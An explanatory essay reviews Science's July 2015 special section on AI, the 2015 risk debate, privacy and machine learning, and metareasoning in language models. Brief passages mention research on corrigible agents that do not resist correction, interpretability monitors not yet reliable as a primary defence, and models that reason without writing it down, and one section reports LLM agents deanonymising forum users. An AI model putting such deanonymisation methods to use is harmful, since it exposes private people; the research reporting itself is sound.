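# Science magazine's July 2015 special issue on artificial intelligence

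## What the issue contained and when it appeared

On 17 July 2015, *Science*, the weekly journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), published a special section on artificial intelligence (AI). It contained eight pieces over 31 pages. Ten researchers, nine at universities and one at Microsoft, wrote most of it. They wrote for scientists in other fields who wanted to know how machines had come to learn from data, handle language and make decisions. Seven weeks later, fifteen scholars complained in *Science* that the section leaned toward optimism.

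Two terms come up throughout, machine learning and the rational agent.

Machine learning means building computer systems that improve at a task through experience, usually in the form of data. A programmer who wants to filter junk mail could write the rules by hand, such as flagging messages that contain a certain word or come from a certain address. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or not, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses mostly match those marks. The measure of success is how well the program classifies new messages. In *Machine learning* (2015), one of the section's reviews, Michael Jordan and Tom Mitchell place the subject at the intersection of computer science and statistics. They credit its recent progress to better algorithms and theory, cheap computing, and the rapid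 growth of online data.

An agent, in AI, is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and goals. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

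Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two roads. The short road gets the parcel there early seven times in ten (worth 10) and otherwise not at all (worth 0), so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The longer road is slower but always works, and is worth 8, so a rational robot takes it. Somebody had to choose the values 10, 8 and 0, and the calculation doesn't test whether they were sensible.

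### The eight pieces

In the journal's contents list, Science's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the pieces come in this order:

- *Rise of the Machines*, by the editors Jelena Stajic, Richard Stone, Gilbert Chin and Brad Wible. Introduction, pages 248–249.
- *The synthetic therapist*, by John Bohannon. News, pages 250–251. A virtual interviewer for people with depression or trauma.
- *Fears of an AI pioneer*, by John Bohannon. News, page 252. An interview with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of AI.
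- *Data, privacy, and the greater good*, by Eric Horvitz and Deirdre Mulligan. Policy Forum, pages 253–255. What machine learning can infer about people, and what the law might do about it.
- *Machine learning: Trends, perspectives, and prospects*, by Jordan and Mitchell. Review, pages 255–260. The methods, their uses and their open problems.
- *Advances in natural language processing*, by Julia Hirschberg and Christopher Manning. Review, pages 261–266. How computers work with human language.
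- *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, by David Parkes and Michael Wellman. Review, pages 267–272. AI systems as economic agents, and the rules they might trade and bargain under.
- *Computational rationality*, by Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum. Review, pages 273–278. How to choose well when thinking itself is costly.

These are three quite different kinds of article, apart from the introduction, and the differences matter for who got to speak about risk.

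The editors of *Science* usually invite specialists to review recent work in their own field and say where they think it is heading, and other specialists referee the text before it appears. Those who accept have normally spent a career on the subject and think it worthwhile, so a review is an unlikely place to find a case against the field. The four reviews had six pages each and filled 24 of the section's 31 pages. They were also the part the profession noticed. Two days after publication, a user of VALSE, a Chinese forum for researchers in computer vision, posted their titles and page numbers under the heading *Science杂志主题:Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and called them an academic feast. The user did not mention the news pieces or the Policy Forum.

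A Policy Forum has more room for argument. AAAS lets authors analyse the policy implications of recent science or discuss how science and society meet, and they may give opinions if they acknowledge other views. In *Engaging policy in science writing*, Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts read all 220 Policy Forums that the journal published from 2011 to 2015, including the one by Horvitz and Mulligan. They rated an article "high" in policy engagement if its authors took a specific position, named who should act and spelled out the action. Slightly under 27 percent met that standard. Almost 33 percent took a position but left the actor or the action vague, and just over 40 percent took no policy position.

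Journalists write the news pages. In advice to freelancers reproduced in Qwoted's *Freelance Journalist*, the journal's news department describes its editors and writers as professional journalists who produce much of the coverage themselves and buy some of the rest from outside. A reporter can interview a worried scientist and publish the concerns without a literature survey or policy proposal. Russell's fears appeared in the section this way, as answers to Bohannon's questions on a single page. Horvitz, by comparison, co-wrote both the Policy Forum and one of the reviews.

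The editors gave risk more prominence than this division of pages suggests. Their title, *Rise of the Machines*, is also the subtitle of a 2003 *Terminator* film, and in the introduction they raised the question of keeping that rise "entirely under human control". They took the rise for granted and focused on who would control it, which is closer to Russell's concern than to the working concerns of most of the reviewers.

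### The synthetic therapist

Bohannon's longer news piece is about a computer program called Ellie and the people who talk to it. Ellie appears on a screen as an animated woman and asks questions such as "How are you doing today?" According to USC Viterbi's *A Virtual Therapist*, the computer scientist Louis-Philippe Morency, the psychologist Albert "Skip" Rizzo and their team built the character at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, in a project named SimSensei. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for it as a way to help veterans with depression and post-traumatic stress. Although the headline calls Ellie a therapist, it only interviews people and looks for signs of illness, and does not treat them.

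The design is based on a suspicion that tone and movement reveal more about a person's state than words do. *Forbes Covers ICT's SimSensei Project* (2014), from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, reports that the system tracks some 60 features while someone talks, including voice pitch, gaze direction and head tilt. It also detects smiles and frowns and reacts to them. *A Body of Work*, a USC Viterbi magazine feature from about the same time, reports that Ellie had interviewed more than 500 people.

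The finding that drew press attention came from an experiment in which every participant talked to a virtual interviewer, Ellie. Some believed that a computer was running it, and others that a human operator was. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid to disclose things. The experiment therefore measured the effect of thinking that nobody is listening. It did not compare Ellie with a human clinician in the room, so the magazine feature somewhat overstates the result when it says that people were willing to reveal more to Ellie "than to a real person". The result is still interesting, because shame is one of the things that keep people with trauma from talking.

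Bohannon's article also described the project as a source of rare data about psychotherapy itself, because every session with a digital interviewer leaves a record, according to the summary in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Science Magazine Features ICT Work Addressing Post-Traumatic Stress* (2015). Rizzo told Bohannon that the aim was "dragging clinical psychology kicking and screaming into the 21st century". But a week after the issue came out, Bohannon said in Science Update's radio item *AI Psychologists* (2015) that virtual psychologists could not yet match the empathy of a human therapist.

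Programs that do attempt treatment have since gone through clinical trials. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave about half four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot that conducts therapy in writing, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by about six points with the chatbot and by fewer than three on the waiting list, a large difference. But the waiting-list group received no treatment, so the trial doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist, which is the comparison Bohannon had in mind.

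### The debate in 2014 and 2015

The special section came out in the middle of an unusually busy year for arguments about AI risk. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that greatly exceed human abilities and how hard they might be to control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the same year to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, then brought AI researchers together with people who shared Bostrom's worry.

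They met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* puts attendance at about 80. The organisers kept the press out and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission. The programme, available in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had separate sessions on the economy, on law and ethics, and on how and when human-level AI might arrive. In a Sunday afternoon session whose title ended with "science or fiction?", Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and two others spoke on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve its own design could very quickly surpass human abilities.

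Several people from the special section helped organise this meeting or took part in it. Russell and Horvitz sat on its scientific organising committee. Russell also gave one of the opening talks, on the long-term future of intelligence, and Mitchell spoke in the session on human-level AI. Parkes appears in the group photograph. Horvitz is missing from both the photograph and the list of participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), so he probably helped plan the conference without attending.

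On 11 January the institute released an open letter whose signers asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". A robust system keeps working as intended when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015) quotes the letter's statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed research topics, including the effects of automation on jobs, law, computer security and the long-run problem of control. World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015) highlights armed drones, workers who lose their jobs to machines and find no others, and doctors who rely on a faulty diagnostic system.

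Statt's headline presented the letter as protection for mankind, and many newspapers did the same. The letter is milder than that. Its signers emphasized the benefits of AI and proposed neither a ban nor a pause, which helps explain why it attracted people who were building the technology. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the end of the year, including Russell, Horvitz, Mitchell, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

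Within weeks, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and it invited researchers to compete for $6 million of that, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. More than 300 applied. On 1 July, sixteen days before the special section appeared, the institute announced 37 winning teams and grants totalling $7 million, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had added to Musk's money. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

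One funded project aimed to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, and another to build small models of a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. Futurism's *Elon Musk backed Future of Life Institute gives out 7 million* names Russell among the winners, for work on AI systems that learn from observation. The institute's list of awards also includes Parkes, for a project on designing the internal rules of AI systems, and Wellman, for one on the threats that AI might pose to financial markets. Parkes and Wellman, who wrote the review on economic reasoning, therefore both held new grants for AI safety when it went to print.

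A second open letter, on autonomous weapons, appeared less than two weeks after the issue. Russell and the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh had worked on it with the Future of Life Institute. Unlike the first letter, it called for a prohibition, which the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes as a global ban on developing offensive autonomous weapons. Thousands had signed by mid-August.

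## Learning from data: large benefits, with privacy as the price

Much of the special section is about learning from data, a more immediate subject than superintelligence or autonomous weapons. Jordan and Mitchell's article, the review of language technology and the Policy Forum all predict that AI's benefits will come from programs that learn from very large collections of data. They also link the pressing harms to this kind of learning, because so much of the data is about people.

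### How Jordan and Mitchell define learning

Jordan and Mitchell define a learning problem by a task, a measure of performance and a type of training experience. In their example of detecting credit-card fraud, the task is to label each transaction "fraud" or "not fraud". The measure might be the share of transactions labeled correctly, and the experience might be a set of past transactions labeled in retrospect.

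They add that a designer could also choose a measure that penalises a missed fraud more heavily than a false alarm. This can change which program counts as better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are fraudulent. A program that never flags anything labels 99 percent of them correctly. A second program catches nine of the ten frauds but also flags 30 honest purchases, so it labels only 96.9 percent correctly. If a missed fraud costs the bank $50 and a false alarm costs $1, though, the first program's errors cost $500 and the second's cost $80.

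Jordan and Mitchell describe a learning algorithm as a search through a large space of candidate programs, guided by training experience. They sort the methods into three paradigms. In supervised learning, the most widely used, the training examples come with the right answers, as in the fraud file. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without answers, and the algorithm looks for structure that the researcher assumes is in the data, such as clusters of customers. In reinforcement learning, the program takes actions and receives rewards. A reward may arrive only after a long series of moves, as in a game, so the program has to work out which moves contributed to it.

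Jordan and Mitchell described deep learning as "one high-impact area" within supervised learning, after listing methods such as decision trees, logistic regression and support vector machines. A deep network consists of many layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer below and passes the result on. During training, the algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Jordan and Mitchell credited such networks, some with billions of parameters, with major gains in computer vision and speech recognition. They did not single out deep learning as the method on which much of the field would converge. The large language models of the 2020s are also deep networks. Jordan's *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) places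 them fully within the machine-learning tradition, with massive quantities of human language as the main novelty.

### Budgets for privacy, communication and time

Jordan and Mitchell treat privacy as a resource, like bandwidth or computing time, that a designer can trade against accuracy. Their tool for this is differential privacy, a guarantee that nobody who sees the output of a computation can reliably tell whether a particular person's data went into it. In its standard form:

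Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are two databases that differ in one person's record, M is the procedure that answers questions about them, and S is any set of possible answers. If ε is close to zero, each answer is almost as likely with that person's record as without it. The usual method is to add random noise. For a simple count, such as the number of patients with some illness, the noise is typically about 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 the published figure is off by about 10. That error hardly matters to a health agency that counts 50,000 cases, but it would make the count from a clinic with a dozen patients meaningless.

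Jordan and Mitchell call this a "tuning knob" and want people to be able to set it for themselves. Someone might reveal most of their genome for research on a disease in the family, but demand much stricter protection if an insurer wants to use it to set rates.

They treat the other two resources, communication and computing time, similarly. Data may sit at several sites because there is too much to move or because of administrative boundaries, so researchers limit how many bits the sites may exchange and study how much accuracy is lost. Computing time also runs short with very large data sets, and one remedy is to work on a sample. Jordan and Mitchell eventually want a system that lets a user set the available time and memory and the required accuracy, then finds a way to meet all three.

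Jordan and Mitchell also hoped for programs that learn the way people do. Most systems in 2015 learned one function from one source of data, whereas a child learns to crawl, then walk, then run. Some researchers, including Mitchell, were building "never-ending" learners meant to operate for years and learn thousands of related skills, each making the next easier. Language models have since acquired a wide range of skills in a single system, though mostly by training on a very large body of text all at once, with little of a child's step-by-step progression. Jordan and Mitchell also hoped for teams in which machines find faint statistical patterns and people use their background knowledge to explain them and suggest new hypotheses.

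### The phone call about an infectious patient

Jordan and Mitchell leave social questions to the last two paragraphs of their review. They ask who will own online data and who will benefit from it, and complain that companies have little reason to share what they collect. To show what society is missing, they propose a system to slow pandemics that would combine emergency-room admissions with location data from phones, card payments and security cameras. If someone you were near yesterday went to hospital with an infectious disease, you would get a phone call telling you which symptoms to watch for.

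They considered this already feasible but said "the laws, customs, culture, or mechanisms" to do it were missing, and they left the choice between privacy and public health to society. They ended by calling on society to consider how to "maximize [machine learning's] benefits". The fifteen scholars of the September letter objected to this line.

Governments had to make that choice in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. South Korea came closest to the proposal. Its health officials used phone location records, card payments and security-camera footage to trace contacts, under powers they had gained after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. They also published the movements of infected people, and strangers identified some of them.

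Apple and Google designed a system that needed far less data. Phones exchanged random, changing codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. People who tested positive could choose to upload their codes, and other phones downloaded the list and checked it against the codes they had picked up. Nobody had to keep a central record of who had met whom, or where. Germany and the United Kingdom were among the many countries that adopted it. The drawback was that health officials learned little from the apps about how the disease was spreading. Jordan and Mitchell were right that there was a trade-off between privacy and health, but better engineering made it possible to warn people using much less personal information than their version would have gathered.

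### Language before the language models

Hirschberg and Manning, in *Advances in natural language processing*, also describe success through data. For decades researchers tried to write down the vocabulary and rules of human languages for computers, but they failed because language is ambiguous. The headline "Teacher strikes idle kids", for example, can be about a labour dispute or an assault. From the 1990s researchers turned to statistics. A group at IBM counted which words and sequences corresponded in the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Simple methods often worked surprisingly well if there was enough text.

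By 2015 speech recognition had improved so much that people routinely talked to their phones, and Hirschberg and Manning attributed most of the improvement to deep learning. A program called PaleoDeepDive extracted facts about fossils from journal articles better than the scientists who volunteered to maintain the database. Translation lagged behind, and free online services produced text that was "only just serviceable" for getting the gist. The French word *bordel* literally means "brothel", but a French speaker who calls a bedroom *un bordel* means that it is a mess, and a translation program needs some knowledge of the world to choose the right meaning.

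Hirschberg and Manning described an "extremely promising" approach to machine translation that was then about a year old. A neural network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. It then produces the translation one word at a time, using each word as input for the next. Today's language models also generate text by predicting the next small piece from what came before, but most use a different kind of network, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017.

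Conversation worked worst of all. Spoken dialogue systems performed fairly well when the designers knew the topic in advance, as with train bookings, but were "not yet very successful" when users could talk about anything. Chatbots that attempted open-ended conversation mostly repeated users' own words with variations. Users often waited seconds for a reply, and the systems had trouble telling a pause from the end of a turn. Most tools also existed only for a few major languages, with almost none for Bengali, Swahili or Punjabi.

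In 2026 people discuss practically any subject with language models, and the four weeks of written therapy in Heinz and colleagues' trial depended on the open-ended conversation that the systems of 2015 could not handle. Hirschberg and Manning got half of the forecast right. They were confident that more data, more computing and deep learning would bring substantial progress in the short term, but they thought the hardest problems, which involved meaning, context and knowledge, would "probably require new discoveries in linguistics and inference". The transformer might count as a discovery about inference, but linguistics contributed little, and much of the progress came from training larger networks on more text.

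Some of their colleagues expected an upheaval. In an essay reprinted as Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017), Manning (2015) compared the arrival of deep learning at the field's conferences to a tsunami. He also recalled that Neil Lawrence, a panellist at a workshop in Lille in summer 2015, had likened language processing to a "rabbit in the headlights". In the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Computer scientists Julia Hirschberg and Christopher Manning discuss advances in natural language*, the interviewer asked whether computers would replace translators, journalists and others who work with words. Manning replied that "writing is an art" and that readers value original ideas that only a human author can provide. His answer did not address translators, but in the review he and Hirschberg had proposed that machines should offer human translators useful suggestions rather than take over the job.

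Their review covers privacy in only a few lines, as a drawback of mining social media. They mention people's wish to control their own data alongside Twitter's limits on downloads, which slowed researchers.

### Inferences that jump categories

In *Data, privacy, and the greater good*, Horvitz and Mulligan discuss privacy more fully than the reviewers did. They begin with postpartum depression, which doctors detect largely from what new mothers tell them. Horvitz and three colleagues had found that changes in a woman's activity and language on Facebook help to predict it. Such a prediction could get her help early, but an employer could make it too. Horvitz and Mulligan call this a "category-jumping" inference because it draws a medical conclusion from nonmedical data. That conclusion may be something she has deliberately kept to herself.

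Differential privacy, the adjustable protection that Jordan and Mitchell describe, is of little use to a mother who posts online. It hides whether the program learned from her posts. But once the program has learned the pattern from thousands of other mothers, anyone who has the program can apply it to what she writes, even if it never learned from her data.

US law in 2015 also gave little protection, because it covered health information mainly according to where it came from. Doctors and health insurers had to keep records of treatment and payment private, but a stranger who inferred depression from public tweets broke no privacy law. In hiring, Horvitz and Mulligan write, an employer who rejects an applicant because a program infers a disability violates the Americans with Disabilities Act, even if the program is wrong. The Act does not apply if the program predicts that the applicant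 will develop a disability later. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act covers only what an employer learns from genetic tests or family history, so an employer who infers an inherited predisposition from other data violates neither law.

Applications meant to help people can still raise privacy concerns. The Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, released a Twitter application named Samaritans Radar (Horvitz and Mulligan call it "Good Samaritan"). It scanned people's tweets for phrases that suggested a crisis and alerted their followers, so that friends could step in. Critics pointed out that those followers could include stalkers and bullies. About 1,200 people signed a petition against the application, regulators took an interest, and the charity shut it down.

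Horvitz and Mulligan want regulation of how organisations use data, in addition to limits on what they collect. Nobody can tell when a harmless-looking record is collected what it will reveal once it is combined with others. A rule about use applies when an employer or lender acts on what the combined data reveal. For such rules to work, people would need rights to see the data about them and correct mistakes. Horvitz and Mulligan acknowledge that companies often prefer use-based rules because they dislike limits on collection. Horvitz worked for Microsoft, but he and Mulligan were "not ready to abandon limits on data collection".

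### Networks that their makers do not understand

European law already gave people some right to learn the logic behind automated decisions, and a stronger version was in preparation. But Horvitz and Mulligan noted that deep networks form internal representations that "their developers themselves may not understand with clarity", and that even a skilled programmer with the source code could not describe exactly how such a system works or predict its outputs. The source code specifies how the network is trained, but what it learns is stored in its parameters, which are unlabeled numbers. A company could therefore be unable to explain a decision even if it were willing to.

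This remark has held up better than almost any other technical one in the special section. Research groups have since spent years trying to break trained networks into components people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which long aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, now gives priority to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The need for interpretability has also grown, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, described a similar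 turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

A rejected job applicant needs only a truthful statement of what counted against them, not a complete account of a network. Horvitz and Mulligan thought high-level descriptions might be possible. The new translation tools could eventually provide them, if anyone can show that the descriptions are accurate.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

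Horvitz and Mulligan also warned that data sets without names rarely stay anonymous. Netflix had released its customers' film ratings for a competition, and outside researchers identified some of the customers by comparing the ratings with other data. That attack required neat tables of ratings, and ordinary forum posts were much safer because a person had to read them and follow up the clues.

Language models can now do this reading. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent with web search. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a larger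 comparison, where 99 of every 100 guesses had to be right, a method adapted from the Netflix attack matched 0.1 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, and a series of steps built on language models matched 45.1 percent.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easy to identify, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not hiding. In a harder test, linking accounts across film discussion groups on Reddit, the figure fell to 2.8 percent. But they also tried the agent on 33 scientists from a set of interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details, and by their own manual checks it named nine correctly. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, by Du, Li and colleagues, describes AutoProfiler, a related system they built that collects people's activity on pseudonymous sites and extracts sensitive personal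 attributes from it.

The danger that Horvitz and Mulligan described was real, and the harm has become cheap to inflict. Their remedy, regulating how data is used, looks weaker. Such rules can restrain an employer or an insurer, which can be found and sued, but they do much less against a stalker with a few dollars and a language model. Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective protection for supposedly anonymous tables was never to release them. They suggest that text deserves similar thought, although the text is what makes online communities worth having. This favours the limits on collection and publication that use-based regulation was meant to relax.

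People cannot easily protect themselves, either. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, showed snippets of text to 240 Americans and asked what a language model could infer about the writer. Their answers were only a little better than chance.

### Jordan's later view

Ten years after the review, Jordan has returned to its question about who benefits from data and given a more definite answer. He regards a language model as a "collectivist" artefact, because anyone who uses one is dealing indirectly with the huge number of people whose writing went into it. *How AI Fails Us*, which Jordan wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, had already treated intelligence as social rather than autonomous, and *Science* published a related argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025).

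Search engines took people's writing for free but sent them readers in return. A language model answers the question itself, so the writers no longer get those readers. Jordan wants markets that pay them. His example is a company that connects musicians with brands, and he sits on its board.

Jordan now describes privacy as part of a market. In his example, a platform serves users and also sells their data to outside buyers. To keep its users, the platform promises to add a certain amount of noise to the data before selling it. Users prefer more noise, but buyers pay less for noisier data, so the platform has to find a level that keeps both. The level of privacy is still adjustable, as it was in 2015, but now competition sets it.

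The scheme relies on users to judge what they are giving up, which Wang and Feamster's participants could not do. It also requires the data to pass through a seller who can add the noise. Lermen and colleagues' agent read posts that were already public, so it needed nobody's permission. Jordan's market could improve the terms on which companies trade personal records, but it would not stop the cheapest attacks, which use public posts.

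Jordan is impatient with the wider debate, which he sees as "hype or hysteria". According to the summary of an interview in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he considers talk of superintelligence a harmful distraction for young researchers. Yet he is less confident about the technology than he and Mitchell sounded in 2015. He says "We are winging it", because the builders of AI have no equivalent of Maxwell's equations, which electrical engineers could build on.

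## Rational machines and the rules they should work under

According to the other two reviews, AI already had a candidate for the theory that Jordan finds missing, namely rational choice, or as close an approximation to it as a system can manage. On this view, most of what remains is a matter of design. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) deals with a single agent that has too little time to think. *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) deals with many agents that trade and bargain, and with the rules they should do it under.

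### When to stop thinking

Gershman and colleagues begin with a driver on the way to give a talk who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit. The best choice is simply the route with the higher chance of arriving on time, but working out which route that is is hard because each one branches into a vast number of possible futures. So the driver also has to decide how long to think, how far ahead to plan and what to think about.

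Their three core ideas generalise this. First, intelligent agents form beliefs and plan actions to maximise expected utility. Second, the exact calculation may take impossibly long in real problems, but a good algorithm can approximate it while taking into account the time and computing resources it uses. Third, the approximation can itself be chosen rationally, either in advance by engineers or evolution, or on the spot by the agent reasoning about its own reasoning, which is called metareasoning.

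The stopping rule comes from the second idea. Let V(t) be the expected value of the action an agent would choose after computing for time t, ignoring the delay, and let C(t) be the value lost to the delay. The agent should maximize V(t) − C(t). Extra computation usually helps less and less while the loss keeps growing, so at some point another second is expected to lose as much as it gains. The expected value of computation is then zero, and the agent should stop and act.

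Horvitz and Geoffrey Rutledge had built a medical program on this principle by 1991. In the session that Gershman and colleagues reproduce, a patient has breathing trouble, and the right treatment depends on a physiological state that the program must infer from a network of probabilities. Exact inference can be far too slow, so the program calculates upper and lower bounds on the relevant probability and gradually narrows the gap. As it does so, it estimates the net benefit of continuing, taking into account that delay is more harmful for some of the possible conditions than for others. When the estimated net benefit reaches zero, the program recommends the best treatment it has found so far.

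The same reasoning can favour very little thought. Suppose someone makes a long series of choices between two options by drawing mental samples, imagined cases that each point to the better option with probability 0.7. With three samples, the person follows the majority, which is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If one sample takes one unit of time, the rate of success is the chance of being right divided by the time spent on thinking and acting together:

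| Samples | Chance of being right | Successes per unit of time if acting takes 10 units | If acting takes 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.064 | 0.0333 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.060 | 0.0341 |

When acting takes 10 units, one sample is better than three, because the two extra samples slow the person down more than they improve the choices. When acting takes 20 units, the extra thinking is a smaller part of the total, and three samples are slightly better. The two are equal at about 16 units. This assumes that a wrong choice only wastes time. Gershman and colleagues likewise limit the argument for one or a few samples to cases where thinking takes a lot of time or effort and most gains and losses are small.

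Deciding how long to think also takes thought, which could lead to an endless regress. "Computational rationality" proposes making that decision with little computation. An agent can follow a policy computed beforehand, or learn from experience roughly what careful planning is worth in a given situation.

### Evidence from brains and behaviour

If people think with only a few samples, they should make characteristic mistakes, and Gershman and colleagues report several. Readers stumble over "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped" because they take "brought" as the main verb, when the sentence means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped. A program that keeps only 20 candidate readings often drops the right one before it reaches the last word. People also overestimate how often lethal accidents and suicides happen, which would make sense for a mind that can imagine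 only a few cases and favours those with the most at stake.

In other experiments, people choosing between two tasks that differ in reward and mental difficulty trade reward against difficulty fairly consistently. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps control attention and effort, correlates with how demanding they find the work. Habits are consistent with a similar trade-off. A moderately trained animal changes its behaviour when experimenters pair its food reward with illness, whereas an extensively trained one keeps working for the food. The reviewers' explanation is that planning is worth the effort early in training, but later the animal's stored values are usually accurate enough to make planning unnecessary.

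Researchers who are free to choose how much effort they assume thinking takes can make almost any error look optimal, so studies that pin down that effort provide better evidence. One such study found that people choose methods for sorting lists that sensibly balance time and accuracy. Even so, Gershman and colleagues conceded that a unifying theory was "mostly a promise". But in *Identifying The Principles, Perhaps The Laws, Of Intelligence*, written that December, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck called the review the most important news of the year and compared the project to Newton's discovery of the laws of motion. Jordan's complaint ten years later suggests that researchers have not yet found such laws for intelligence.

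The review described an approach to the board game Go that soon proved successful. Monte Carlo tree search, then the leading method for the game, plays out many possible continuations and spends more of its trials on those that look promising. A deep network, after long training, can judge a position without playing it out. Gershman and colleagues noted that the two together beat either alone, and thought the combination might explain how people can be fast, accurate and flexible at once. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which joined tree search to deep networks, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. The company announced the result in January 2016, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March. Four of AlphaGo's developers had written the paper that the review cited on the combination.

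### Language models that decide how long to reason

Many language models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Every token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and costs money, so the driver's problem has become a commercial one. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, its Claude models decide for each request whether to think and how much. Developers set an effort level, from "low", at which Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, to "max", at which it always thinks, with no limit on depth. Lowering the level works somewhat like raising the price of thinking, but the documentation describes the setting only as soft guidance and mentions no calculation of expected value.

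Researchers disagree about how well models ration their reasoning. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles in which two of several variables determine an output. A solver can test the pairs one at a time, or go through the observations and eliminate the pairs that each one contradicts. Elimination requires keeping track of more, but it saves work when there are many candidates. The models shifted towards it as the number of variables rose, though they shifted less, or hardly at all, on puzzles where a single observation rules out few pairs. The models had no explicit reward for saving computation, and Hu and colleagues conclude that this kind of rationality emerges by itself. Their experiment does not establish this, because it did not measure how much computation each strategy takes a model. The models may instead have learned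 from human writing that people use elimination when there are many options.

A more direct test suggests the opposite. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, showing the points for each problem and setting one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked from the top down instead of starting with problems that offered many points for little work, as a good student would. In the 20-question exams, the effort spent on a problem had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its points. In a set of ten-question exams, about a third of the reasoning went to problems that the same model had failed even with a generous budget for that problem alone.

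Asking the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but the points each problem was worth still had little effect on how they spread it. The two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest problems came first and were worth least than when the easy, valuable ones came first. Those two were versions of DeepSeek-V4, and the others were smaller open models, so the leading systems of late 2026 may do better. But the models failed at choosing among problems, and being good at solving individual problems did not prevent that.

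So far, metareasoning has worked best when engineers build it in deliberately, as Horvitz and Rutledge did. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. Its average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. It was more accurate in the brief modes than in the long one, which suggests that it was sorting problems by difficulty. *Think or Not?* (2025) describes a simpler rule that stops the reasoning once the model's confidence in an answer passes a threshold. Unlike the 2015 rule, it doesn't depend on how much the answer matters or how urgent it is. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent with an explicit step for deciding how to use its remaining computation. In tests with three frontier models on four benchmarks, this agent beat the ordinary version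 in every matched comparison at the main budget settings.

### Machina economicus

Economists have long built theories around *homo economicus*, a person who always makes the best choice available, though critics object that no such person exists. Parkes and Wellman point out that AI researchers are trying to build a machine that chooses this way, which they call *machina economicus*. They suggest that theories that describe people poorly may describe such machines better.

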